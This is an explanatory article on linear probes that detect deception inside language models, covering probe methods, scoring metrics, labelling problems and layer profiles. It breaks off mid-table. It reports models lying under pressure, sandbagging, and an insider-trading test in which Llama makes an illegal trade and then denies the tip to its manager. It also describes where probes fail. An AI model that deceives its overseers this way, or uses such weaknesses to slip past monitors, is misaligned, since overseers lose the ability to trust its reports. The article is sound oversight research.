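# Linear probes for deception in language models: layers, directions and model size

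## What a deception probe is and how it is scored

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network without changing the network itself. A deception probe is a linear probe trained to distinguish a language model's deceptive responses from its honest ones. It takes as input a set of numbers that the model computes while writing a response, and it outputs a single score, which should be higher for deceptive responses. Researchers are interested in these probes because a well-made false answer can look exactly like a true one, in which case a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. A probe may still separate them if the computation behind the two answers differs.

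It is hard to decide what counts as a lie in the training data, but the probing method only requires that every example be labeled deceptive or honest.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, the token's embedding, and runs these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At a given token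 position, after k layers, it is

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

where e is the embedding and each o is what one layer added. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

What an early layer adds to this sum stays readable in later layers unless one of them cancels it. The individual coordinates of h also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. A probe therefore looks for a direction in the space, that is, a weighted combination of all the coordinates, rather than a single coordinate.

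Recording an activation means copying h at a chosen layer as the model processes a token. This requires access to the model's internals, which people who only send prompts to a company's service do not have. Researchers can copy the vectors while the model writes or feed the finished transcript back through the model afterwards. The replay yields the same numbers, apart from rounding, if the tokens are identical, because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how deception relates to confidence, had to restore the tokens that mark one model's output channels before replaying its stored responses.

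Researchers have to choose which layer and which tokens a probe reads, because a model produces a large number of activations. Llama-2-7B, one of two models probed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in each layer, which comes to about 26 million numbers for a 200-token response. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give the layer as a relative depth, which is its number divided by the number of layers in the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage and deception, fits a separate probe at each of six relative depths between 0.3 and 0.9.

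### Two ways to get a direction

The usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate of h, and w·h is the sum of each coordinate times its weight. This equals the projection of h onto the direction of w, times the length of w. The constant b shifts the score, and the sigmoid maps it to a number between 0 and 1 that we can read as the probability of deception.

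Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y·s)) over the training examples, where s = w·h + b and y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example with s = 3 has a loss of 0.05 and one with s = −3 has a loss of 3.05, so confident mistakes influence the fit most. *Telling FIBS* divides the activations by their typical length, then minimises this loss at each layer it tests.

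Probes overfit easily. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Performance on the training examples is therefore not evidence that a probe works, so researchers report scores on examples they held back. They also penalise large weights to reduce overfitting. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which trains probes at every layer of four models, tries four strengths of that penalty with three-fold cross-validation. This method fits a probe on two thirds of the training data, checks it on the remaining third, and repeats until each third has been used for checking.

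The mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation over the deceptive examples and μ₀ is the mean over the honest ones. The score of a new activation h is δ·h. Marks and Tegmark (2023), who studied true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend this method under the name mass-mean probing. They argue that logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, and that its direction can differ from the one along which the model represents the feature of interest. The two-Gaussian case below shows exactly how the two directions differ.

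### Which tokens to read

A probe takes one vector as input, but a response has many tokens, each with its own vector. One common choice is to use the vector at the last token. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* does this on the grounds that the model has by then committed to an honest or deceptive answer, and attention can have carried information forward from all the earlier tokens. But the vector at a position also depends heavily on the token there. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each statement, the strongest patterns in the activations sometimes grouped together statements ending in "China", whether true or false, so they switched to the punctuation mark after the last word.

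The alternative is to average h over the whole response. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to scoring every token and averaging the pre-sigmoid scores. Averaging reduces noise that varies from token to token, but it also dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. If 5 tokens out of 200 carry the signal, it is 40 times weaker in the average than in those tokens. In *Confidently Deceptive*, a few components dominated the averaged activations, and the largest of them varied with the length of the response. A probe on such averages can therefore end up detecting length.

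Some designs mix the two. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, train the probe on individual response tokens and apply it to the average at test time. They also try a different reading point, where they append a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, fill in "No" as the answer, and read the final token.

### Scores, thresholds and rankings

In a made-up example, a probe scores nine responses. The four deceptive ones score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five honest ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

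AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Four deceptive and five honest examples make 20 pairs. The deceptive scores of 0.95 and 0.80 are each higher than all five honest scores, 0.60 is higher than four of them, and 0.30 is higher than three. The deceptive example therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all doesn't change it.

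Acting on a score requires a threshold, though. At 0.5, this probe catches three of the four deceptive responses (75%) and passes four of the five honest ones (80%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 77.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers balanced accuracy to 62.5%, even though the probe and its ranking of the responses stay the same. Plain accuracy, the share of all responses classified correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. If one response in a thousand is a lie, a detector that never flags a response has 99.9% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

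The true positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of deceptive responses a probe catches when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of honest ones. With five honest examples, that allows no false positives, so the threshold sits just above the highest honest score, 0.70, and the probe catches two of the four deceptive responses, or 50%. Real test sets need to be much larger for this measure to be meaningful. Even with 200 honest responses, the two or three highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

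AUROC and results at a fixed threshold can disagree badly, as they do in tests by Moustafa and colleagues. One test set puts Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model, in a harmful context and counts a knowingly wrong choice as a lie. On those questions, their mean-difference probe at a relative depth of 0.2 had an AUROC of 0.62 but caught 0% of the lies at the default threshold of 0.5. On a different test set, the mean-difference probe from a relative depth of 0.66 caught 90% of the lies with an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. It caught so many because it flagged most responses. If a threshold catches 90% of lies and flags a share f of honest responses, the AUROC is at least 0.9 × (1 − f), so an AUROC of 0.44 means the probe flagged more than half of the honest responses. Recall (the share of lies caught) is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

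### The two-Gaussian picture

A simple statistical model connects the geometry of activations to these metrics. Suppose honest and deceptive activations are normally distributed around means μ₀ and μ₁, with the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. Real activations don't fit these distributions exactly, but the model is good enough to reason with.

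Choose any direction w and score each activation by w·h. The scores in each class are again normal. Their means lie wᵀδ apart, and both have standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). What matters is the gap measured in standard deviations:

d′(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

To find the best w, write wᵀδ as wᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹δ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

wᵀδ ≤ √(wᵀΣw) · √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

with equality when w points along Σ⁻¹δ. So the best linear direction is Σ⁻¹δ, and the largest separation any linear probe can reach is

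d′ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds it, given unlimited data from two such Gaussians.

The metrics can be computed from d′ using Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With the threshold halfway between the two means, each mean is d′/2 standard deviations from it, so accuracy on balanced classes is Φ(d′/2). AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn deceptive response scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one. In units where each class has variance 1, the difference between the two scores has mean d′ and variance 2, so AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). A threshold that flags 1% of honest responses is 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean, so the true positive rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

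| d′ | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 95% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a probe misses nearly two thirds of the lies at a strict threshold. The AUROC scale is also compressed near the top, so an increase from 0.98 to 0.998 is as large in d′ as one from 0.76 to 0.92.

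When the coordinates vary independently of one another, d′² is the sum of the squared separations along each coordinate. A probe can therefore do very well even when no single coordinate separates the classes strongly. For example, a hundred coordinates that each separate the classes by only 0.3 standard deviations together reach d′ = 3.

When coordinates are correlated, correcting for the correlation can improve a probe on the data it was fitted to but make it worse on other data. Suppose two coordinates each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Deception shifts the first by 2 and doesn't affect the second, which might track response length. The mean-difference probe uses only the first coordinate and gets d′ = 2. The best direction, proportional to (1, −0.8), subtracts the noise that the coordinates share, which raises d′ to 3.3 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. On a new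 dataset where the coordinates are uncorrelated, the mean-difference probe still has d′ = 2, but the corrected probe drops to 1.6 because subtracting the second coordinate now only adds noise.

This is roughly what happens with probes for truth. A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared eight ways of fitting a probe across 18 datasets on Llama-2-13B-chat. The version with the Σ⁻¹ correction did better than the plain mean difference on the dataset it was trained on, but worse on the others. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the training and test examples come from the same dataset.

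### When lies are rare

AUROC, balanced accuracy and the true positive rate at 1% false positives do not depend on how common deception is, but the share of flagged responses that are deceptive does. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives, as in the d′ = 4 row of the table. Out of 100,000 responses, the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 9% of the 1,094 flagged responses are deceptive.

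In general, with a share π of deceptive responses, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% with the catch rate unchanged. Under the two-Gaussian assumption, that requires a d′ of about 4.75 and an AUROC above 0.999. Test sets with a few hundred honest responses are too small to measure a false positive rate that low.

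Whether 9% precision is too low depends on how the alarms are used. If an alarm blocks the response or counts as proof that the model lied, about ten honest responses are blocked or treated as lies for every lie caught. If an alarm sends the transcript to a human reader, 9% works well, because the reader finds 95 of the 100 lies by reading 1,094 transcripts instead of 100,000.

### Origins

The word "probe" in this sense comes from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of networks such as ResNet-50 and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed throughout the network. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input of ResNet-50 to 31% at its last block. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models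 Without Supervision*, trained a linear probe for truth without labels. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with a penalty for probabilities near 50%. On average the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. A reply, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can pass the same consistency test, so passing it does not show that a probe has found knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell used labelled data, consisting of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, and reached 71% to 83% accuracy on topics absent from training, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small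 neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, but later work on linear probes used their data.

Marks and Tegmark responded to doubts about these results, including Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the Azaria–Mitchell classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". They built datasets of simple statements and their negations, and found that linear probes generalized across topics better in larger Llama-2 models. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied the speaker's honesty rather than the statement's truth. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest about the same facts, took the differences between the paired activations and used the main axis of those differences as their direction. This direction distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time on held-out examples. They summed the scores over 20 middle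 layers to make a token-by-token lie detector, which they demonstrated on a handful of scenarios. They also drew a distinction that much of the earlier work had not needed: a truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Separating true sentences from false ones is therefore not enough to detect lying, and in many cases the model had only read the sentences.

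## The examples probes learn from and what their labels mean

A probe learns to separate two sets of examples, so the rule researchers used to sort those examples defines "deceptive". The rule varies widely between datasets, and a probe that scores well under one rule can fail under another.

### Falsehoods, lies and strategic deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model that writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney is lying only if it believes that's false. If it has learned the wrong capital, it is mistaken. Everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive, which this definition leaves out.

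An answer is instructed deception if the prompt told the model to answer falsely. The model may know that Australia's capital is Canberra, but it has no goal of its own in hiding this, and the person who wrote the prompt isn't fooled. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, where a model tries to give its users false beliefs in order to pursue a goal. A monitor mainly has to catch this kind, since an operator who ordered a lie already knows about it. Strategic deception doesn't require a false statement. For example, a trading assistant that attributes an illegal trade to "market analysis" and leaves out the inside tip may have written nothing untrue.

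As a working definition, "belief" means roughly what the model would answer if nothing in the context gave it a reason to answer otherwise. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the belief in the same context in which it makes the false statement. They say that *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of test sets by Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, accepts a belief that the model holds in any context. The two standards can give different results in role-play, where a model that knows a fact in ordinary conversation might carry on as if the fact were otherwise.

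### Labels that come from the task

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered subjects such as nutrition, business ethics and US foreign policy. A language model first rated how much each question depended on factual recall and how easily someone could argue for each option, and the researchers dropped unsuitable questions. They then showed each model two options and asked for a short, persuasive argument for one of them. They allowed it to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. Finally, they checked whether the model had followed these instructions.

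An argument for the wrong option counts as deceptive and an argument for the right option as honest. For example, one model had to argue that a strategic alliance is a formal agreement to share knowledge, a definition the answer key marks as wrong. The instruction has the same wording in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a request to lie, as it could in most other datasets.

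The weakness is that the labels depend on the answer key, and Boxo and colleagues do not report checking whether the model believes the keyed answers. Suppose a model believes the right option on 70% of the questions and the wrong one on 30%. Then 30% of its "deceptive" arguments are sincere, and 30% of its "honest" ones defend an option it believes to be false. A perfect detector of false claims would match every label, but a perfect detector of disbelief would match only 70%. Small models get more exam questions wrong, so the mismatch is probably worst for them. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that asking for incorrect arguments captures true deception, because models arguably lack the consistency that intention requires and the explicit prompt heavily influences the result.

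*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. The simplest uses 1,000 factual questions, about a third each from MMLU and two collections of trivia and search questions. The model answers every question twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for honesty and once under one that asks for a deliberately false answer. The study labels each response according to its prompt, regardless of what the model writes. When it searched the "deceptive" responses for the correct answer, it found it in 29% to 41% of them, depending on the model, but kept these responses to avoid selection bias. On multiple-choice questions, the search found the correct answer in more than half of the "deceptive" responses. The search also misses some correct answers. One response said the musical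 *South Pacific* is set during "World War II", and the search counted it as a lie because the answer key has "WWII".

The other two datasets have no such check. One consists of 1,000 role-play scenarios in which a character has to deceive someone, and these often have no fixed truth to compare against. The other, called MASK, contains responses constructed so that the model's stated answer contradicts an estimate of its belief. It comes from *Mesa and Mask*, a 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, not from the MASK benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025.

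A fourth dataset was supposed to cover sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An example qualified only if the model answered correctly under an honest prompt and incorrectly under a sandbagging prompt. Out of up to 2,000 questions per model, at most one qualified. The questions may have been too hard for the smaller models, or the sandbagging prompt may have been too weak.

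### Evidence that the model knew better

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector for AIs* that labels like these are hard to trust. Cooney and colleagues, who relay and extend the argument, say that testing a lie detector requires examples in which the model certainly lied. Such examples are hard to identify because a lie depends on what the model believes, and different beliefs can produce the same output. A model may give a false answer because it is ignorant, because it has adopted the beliefs of a role it is playing, or because training gave it a reflexive answer to certain questions. If the detector doesn't flag such an answer, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have lied.

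The argument is also circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it wrote is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method already exposes, at least in some setting. The tests leave out lies that no method exposes, so results may look better than they would in the cases that matter most.

For plain facts, researchers can partly check whether a false answer is a lie by asking the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute do this in their Varied Deception dataset. They start from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and use another model to remove questions with wrong or non-unique answers. They keep a question only if the tested model answers it correctly under a neutral prompt. Each remaining question appears once with a random honesty-inducing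 system prompt and once with a random lie-inducing one, from a set of 64 of each kind. The lie-inducing prompts range from direct orders to pressure and role-play, and half of these also tell the model to stick to its lie when challenged. The test set has about 5,000 samples. Another 3,000 samples, used for tuning, have different questions and 10 other prompts of each kind.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model knows something when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model knows 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. A filter that keeps the questions it answers correctly will keep about 70% of them, and one in seven of those will be a lucky guess. If the model has to answer correctly under three different phrasings and guesses afresh each time, lucky guesses fall to about 1% of the questions kept. Answers to open-ended trivia questions are much harder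 to guess, so a single correct answer is stronger evidence.

In its harm-pressure setting, *Liars' Bench* phrases the same question in several ways. The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly under a harmful one, the incorrect answer counts as a lie, which the model may have told to avoid helping with the harm. Because nobody tells the model to lie, this setting is closer to strategic deception than most. The collection also includes direct instructions to deceive, a game in which the model has to convince a user of something, and models trained to lie.

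The filter still relies on a correct answer key. Cooney and colleagues checked the WMDP questions using a model with its refusal training removed. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers and 2% as having no correct answer. A similar check of Llama-3.3-70B's harm-pressure responses contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model can also be wrong, and Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much label errors affect published results. But if only half of the contradicted labels are wrong, about one in six supposed lies in the harm-pressure set is mislabeled.

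Known-answer filtering also does not show that the model still holds the belief under the lie-inducing prompt. Cooney and colleagues accept this limitation for role-play and treat Varied Deception mainly as a tool for comparing detectors. The filter does not extend to hidden goals, because a model may have a reason to conceal its goal under a neutral prompt too. For models trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues instead look for the belief in the model's written reasoning.

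| Dataset | An example counts as deceptive if | Evidence of belief | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for MMLU options | the assigned option is wrong | none | a false claim, argued on request |
| Contrasting system prompts | the prompt asks for a false answer | none | an instruction to deceive, obeyed or not |
| Role-play scenarios | the character has to deceive | none | deception within an assigned role |
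| MASK set from *Mesa and Mask* | the answer contradicts the estimated belief | part of the construction | a statement the model seems to disbelieve |
| Varied Deception | the prompt calls for a lie | correct answer under a neutral prompt | an instructed lie about a known fact |
| *Liars' Bench*, harm pressure | the answer is wrong in a harmful context | correct answers under harmless phrasings | an uninstructed lie about a known fact |

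### From one-word instructions to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research asked whether a probe trained on very simple examples could detect strategic deception. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open-weight model from Meta. Their main training set adapts the paired instructions of Zou and colleagues. In each pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both cases, the researchers inserted the same true sentence as the model's reply, for instance that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They discarded the last five tokens of the sentence so that what remained could still end truthfully or falsely.

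This training set contains no lies, because every sentence is true and the model writes none of the replies. The two examples in each pair differ only in their instruction, so the label can only record which instruction was given. Researchers hope that the instruction to deceive makes the model intend to deceive, and that the same internal state occurs when the model deceives without being told to.

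The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 22, a relative depth of 0.28. It is fitted to every remaining token separately, after rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, and its score for a response is the average over the response's tokens. The tests use responses that Llama wrote itself, in four settings:

- In the role-play set, the model plays a person with a motive to lie, such as a student whose professor asks why an essay is late.
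- In the insider-trading report, it acts as a trading assistant under pressure to make a profit and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Llama made the trade in 25% of runs. The researchers kept those runs and looked at whether its report to its manager admitted the tip.
- In the insider-trading confirmation, the manager of a model that had not clearly admitted the tip asks outright whether it knew about the merger. In 96% of cases it denied it.
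- In the sandbagging set, the system prompt tells the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science and correct answers to everything else.

OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the responses in the first three settings as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. In the sandbagging set, the prompt tells Llama to work out the correct answer in writing before inventing a wrong one, and a response counts as deceptive only if the final answer differs from the one it worked out. This is better evidence of what the model believes than most datasets offer, although the prompt instructs it to deceive. In the role-play and insider-trading sets, no prompt tells Llama to lie, and the scenario only gives it a motive and an opportunity.

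| Test set | Honest | Ambiguous | Deceptive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider-trading report | 669 | 324 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider-trading confirmation | 24 | 2 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 64 | 420 | 0.983 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues excluded ambiguous responses, almost a quarter of the role-play and report sets, when calculating the AUROCs. They acknowledge that removing these hard cases risks making the probes look better than they are. The confirmation result is based on only 24 honest responses. The team also dropped a fifth setting, in which an auditor questions a company's AI assistant, because they couldn't tell whether Llama's false answers were lies or confusion. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda later described this problem, and Chughtai worked on both papers.

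Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted a monitor that rarely flags ordinary conversations, so they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of Llama's responses to Alpaca, a set of everyday requests unrelated to deception. They report that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at that threshold. The 1% rate applies only to the Alpaca responses, and the probe also flagged many honest responses to the test prompts. The team suspects that the probe partly detects whether a scenario has anything to do with deception. This would help it distinguish deceptive responses from responses to everyday requests, but make it less accurate in workplaces where the temptation to deceive is common.

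Individual errors fit this suspicion. In one role-play, an employee admits to having exaggerated their part in a project. The response is labeled honest, but its score is at the top of the range for everyday requests. In another, a student invents a family emergency, and the probe scores the excuse as deceptive but the apology around it as honest, which pulls the average just below the threshold.

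The second training set consisted of role-play responses. Both the honest and the deceptive examples come from scenarios that reward lying, so a probe can't separate them by recognising such scenarios. The probe trained on this set did slightly better than the main probe on the insider-trading report, but much worse on sandbagging and at telling deceptive responses from everyday ones. One explanation the team offers for the sandbagging result is that the main probe had to generalise less, because its paired training instructions and the sandbagging prompt both tell the model to lie.

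GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when given the full transcripts, where Llama's reasoning often stated the plan to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that a direction learned from one-word instructions carries over to blatant deception in richer settings, but it doesn't test deception that a reader would miss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the method promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

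### A threshold over tokens or over responses

Cooney and colleagues re-implemented this method and could reproduce the published catch rate only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the token scores in each everyday response and setting the threshold at the value that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the value that 1% of the tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give no corrected figures for the insider-trading and sandbagging sets.

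A made-up example shows how the two thresholds can differ. Suppose there are 100 everyday responses. Ninety-five have 200 tokens each, of which 4 score 1 and the rest score 0. The other five have 10 tokens each. Within each of these five, every token has the same score, and the scores for the five responses are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

Pooling gives 19,050 tokens, so the top 1% is about 190 tokens. These are the 50 tokens from the short responses and 140 of the many tokens that score 1, which puts the threshold at 1. But a response's score is the average of its token scores, and all five short responses average more than 1, so the threshold flags 5% of responses instead of the intended 1%. To flag only one response in 100, the threshold must be above 3. A deceptive response with an average of 2 counts as caught under the pooled threshold but missed under the correct one.

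The catch rate went down with the correct threshold, so that threshold must be higher than the original, which flagged more than 1% of everyday responses. High scores concentrated in short responses would explain this, but Cooney and colleagues don't report the cause. If the high scores had instead been isolated tokens in long responses, averaging would have diluted them, so the correct threshold would have been lower and the catch rate would have gone up.

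The two studies may differ in more than the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.998 for deceptive against everyday responses on every test set. But a probe that misses 26.8% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives misses at least that many at every stricter threshold, so its AUROC can be at most 1 − 0.01 × 0.268, or about 0.9973. Either the replication produced somewhat different scores, perhaps from newly sampled responses, or the original AUROC was also calculated differently.

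The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs in the table. The catch rate was already sensitive to the choice of layer before the correction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that moving the probe two layers later cut it to nearly zero on both insider-trading sets, although the probe still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones reasonably well.

### How much depends on the training prompt

If the training examples differ only in the instruction, its wording should matter a lot. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open-weight model from Google. The training examples were again true sentences that followed contrasting instructions. The researchers varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and scored each probe on 150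 responses from three deception datasets.

They then split the variance in AUROC among these choices. The prompt's share is the variance of the average AUROC for each prompt, divided by the total variance. The prompt accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% was unexplained.

These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. They had another model write 57 new prompt pairs. Of these, 34 vary the wording of the honest–dishonest contrast, 16 target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, and 7 are controls for behaviors that aren't deceptive, such as joking. A probe trained to detect joking should detect lies poorly, so if the controls were included in the comparison, they raised the prompt's share. A narrower set of prompts would have lowered it.

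The best prompt also varied between test sets. Across ten test sets, the original honest-or-deceptive prompt averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and using the best deception-specific prompt for each set raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on part of Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, which gives a model an incentive to lie and measures the model's beliefs separately. The original probe scored 0.374 there, which means it tended to rank honest responses above lies. A prompt about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697. On the convincing game from *Liars' Bench*, the original probe already scored 0.984, and the best alternative added 0.001.

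Part of the average gain comes from selection, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best prompt for each test set by its score on that same test set. With about 200 responses, chance moves an AUROC by roughly 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good, independent probes would beat their average by about 0.07. The real effect of selection is smaller because many of the probes give similar scores. It can't explain the gain of 0.32 on MASK, but it could explain much of the improvement on other sets.

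Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive and not the content of the statement. The small share for the set of facts supports the claim about content. But the two examples in a training pair differ only in the instruction, so a probe that detected traces of the instruction rather than intent would depend on the prompt just as strongly. Natarajan and colleagues also note that the targeted prompts may work for reasons unrelated to the kind of deception each is meant to target.

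The same method gave very different results on the two models. On sandbagging, probes trained with the original prompt reached an AUROC of 0.983 with Llama-3.3-70B but 0.518, close to chance, with Gemma 2 9B. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained Gemma probes on part of each test set and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Gemma's activations therefore separate the two classes in nearly every set, but often along a different direction from the one learned with the generic instruction.

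The low share for the layer needs similar caution because the comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31. It cannot show how much the choice of layer would matter across the whole network.

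## Where in the network the signal appears

The three layers that Natarajan and colleagues compared lie between 48% and 74% of the way through Gemma 2 9B. To see how well probes work across the whole network, researchers make a layer profile. They run every example through the model once and save the residual stream at a chosen token after each layer. Then they fit a separate probe for each layer, score it on held-out examples and plot the scores against relative depth. This takes little computation or storage. For 2,000 examples, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers and 3,840 numbers per token at each layer, produces about 370 million numbers, which fit in less than a gigabyte.

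A high score at some layer means that a linear probe can read the label there, but an earlier layer may have computed it, since what one layer writes usually stays readable in the next ones. The layer where the score starts to rise is therefore better evidence of where the information comes from than the layer where it peaks. The information may already exist before the rise, in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the score falls near the end, later layers have made the label harder to separate. These layers prepare the next token, and what they write for that purpose can add variation along the directions a probe needs.

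### Three stages in Qwen, a plateau in Gemma

Boxo and colleagues measured probe accuracy across the layers of six Qwen 2.5 models, two of which DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. Their probes read the last token of each argument, because averaging over tokens made them less accurate. Accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. They report this peak for all model sizes, but it means little for the smallest models. Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance, so its peak is mostly noise.

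On general text tasks, features from intermediate layers often work better than features from the last layer, which specialises in predicting the next token. A peak in probe performance at or just after the middle of the network would therefore not be specific to deception.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found a very different profile in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On its factual questions, where a system prompt asks for either an honest or a false answer, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers. From 30% of the depth onward, it stayed above 0.996 in every model, with no drop at the end. The switch from accuracy to AUROC can't explain the difference in the early layers, because an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to an accuracy of about 93% under the two-Gaussian model.

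The lack of a visible late decline in the Gemma probes is weaker evidence of a difference. In the two-Gaussian model, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% lowers d′ by about 0.33. Near the ceiling, the same loss lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.996, which is too small a change to see on a plot. The Gemma probes could therefore have the slight late decline that Boxo and colleagues describe without showing it.

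The plateau also makes the peak hard to locate. The Gemma study estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the examples with replacement many times and finds the best layer each time. The table gives the median peak, the interval containing 95% of the peaks, and the single best layer that the study used for its other results. The study excluded the first 30% of each network when choosing that single layer.

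| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Median peak depth | 95% interval | Best layer after the first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 50.0% | 27–96% | 8 (31%) |
| 4B | 34 | 17.6% | 3–94% | 33 (97%) |
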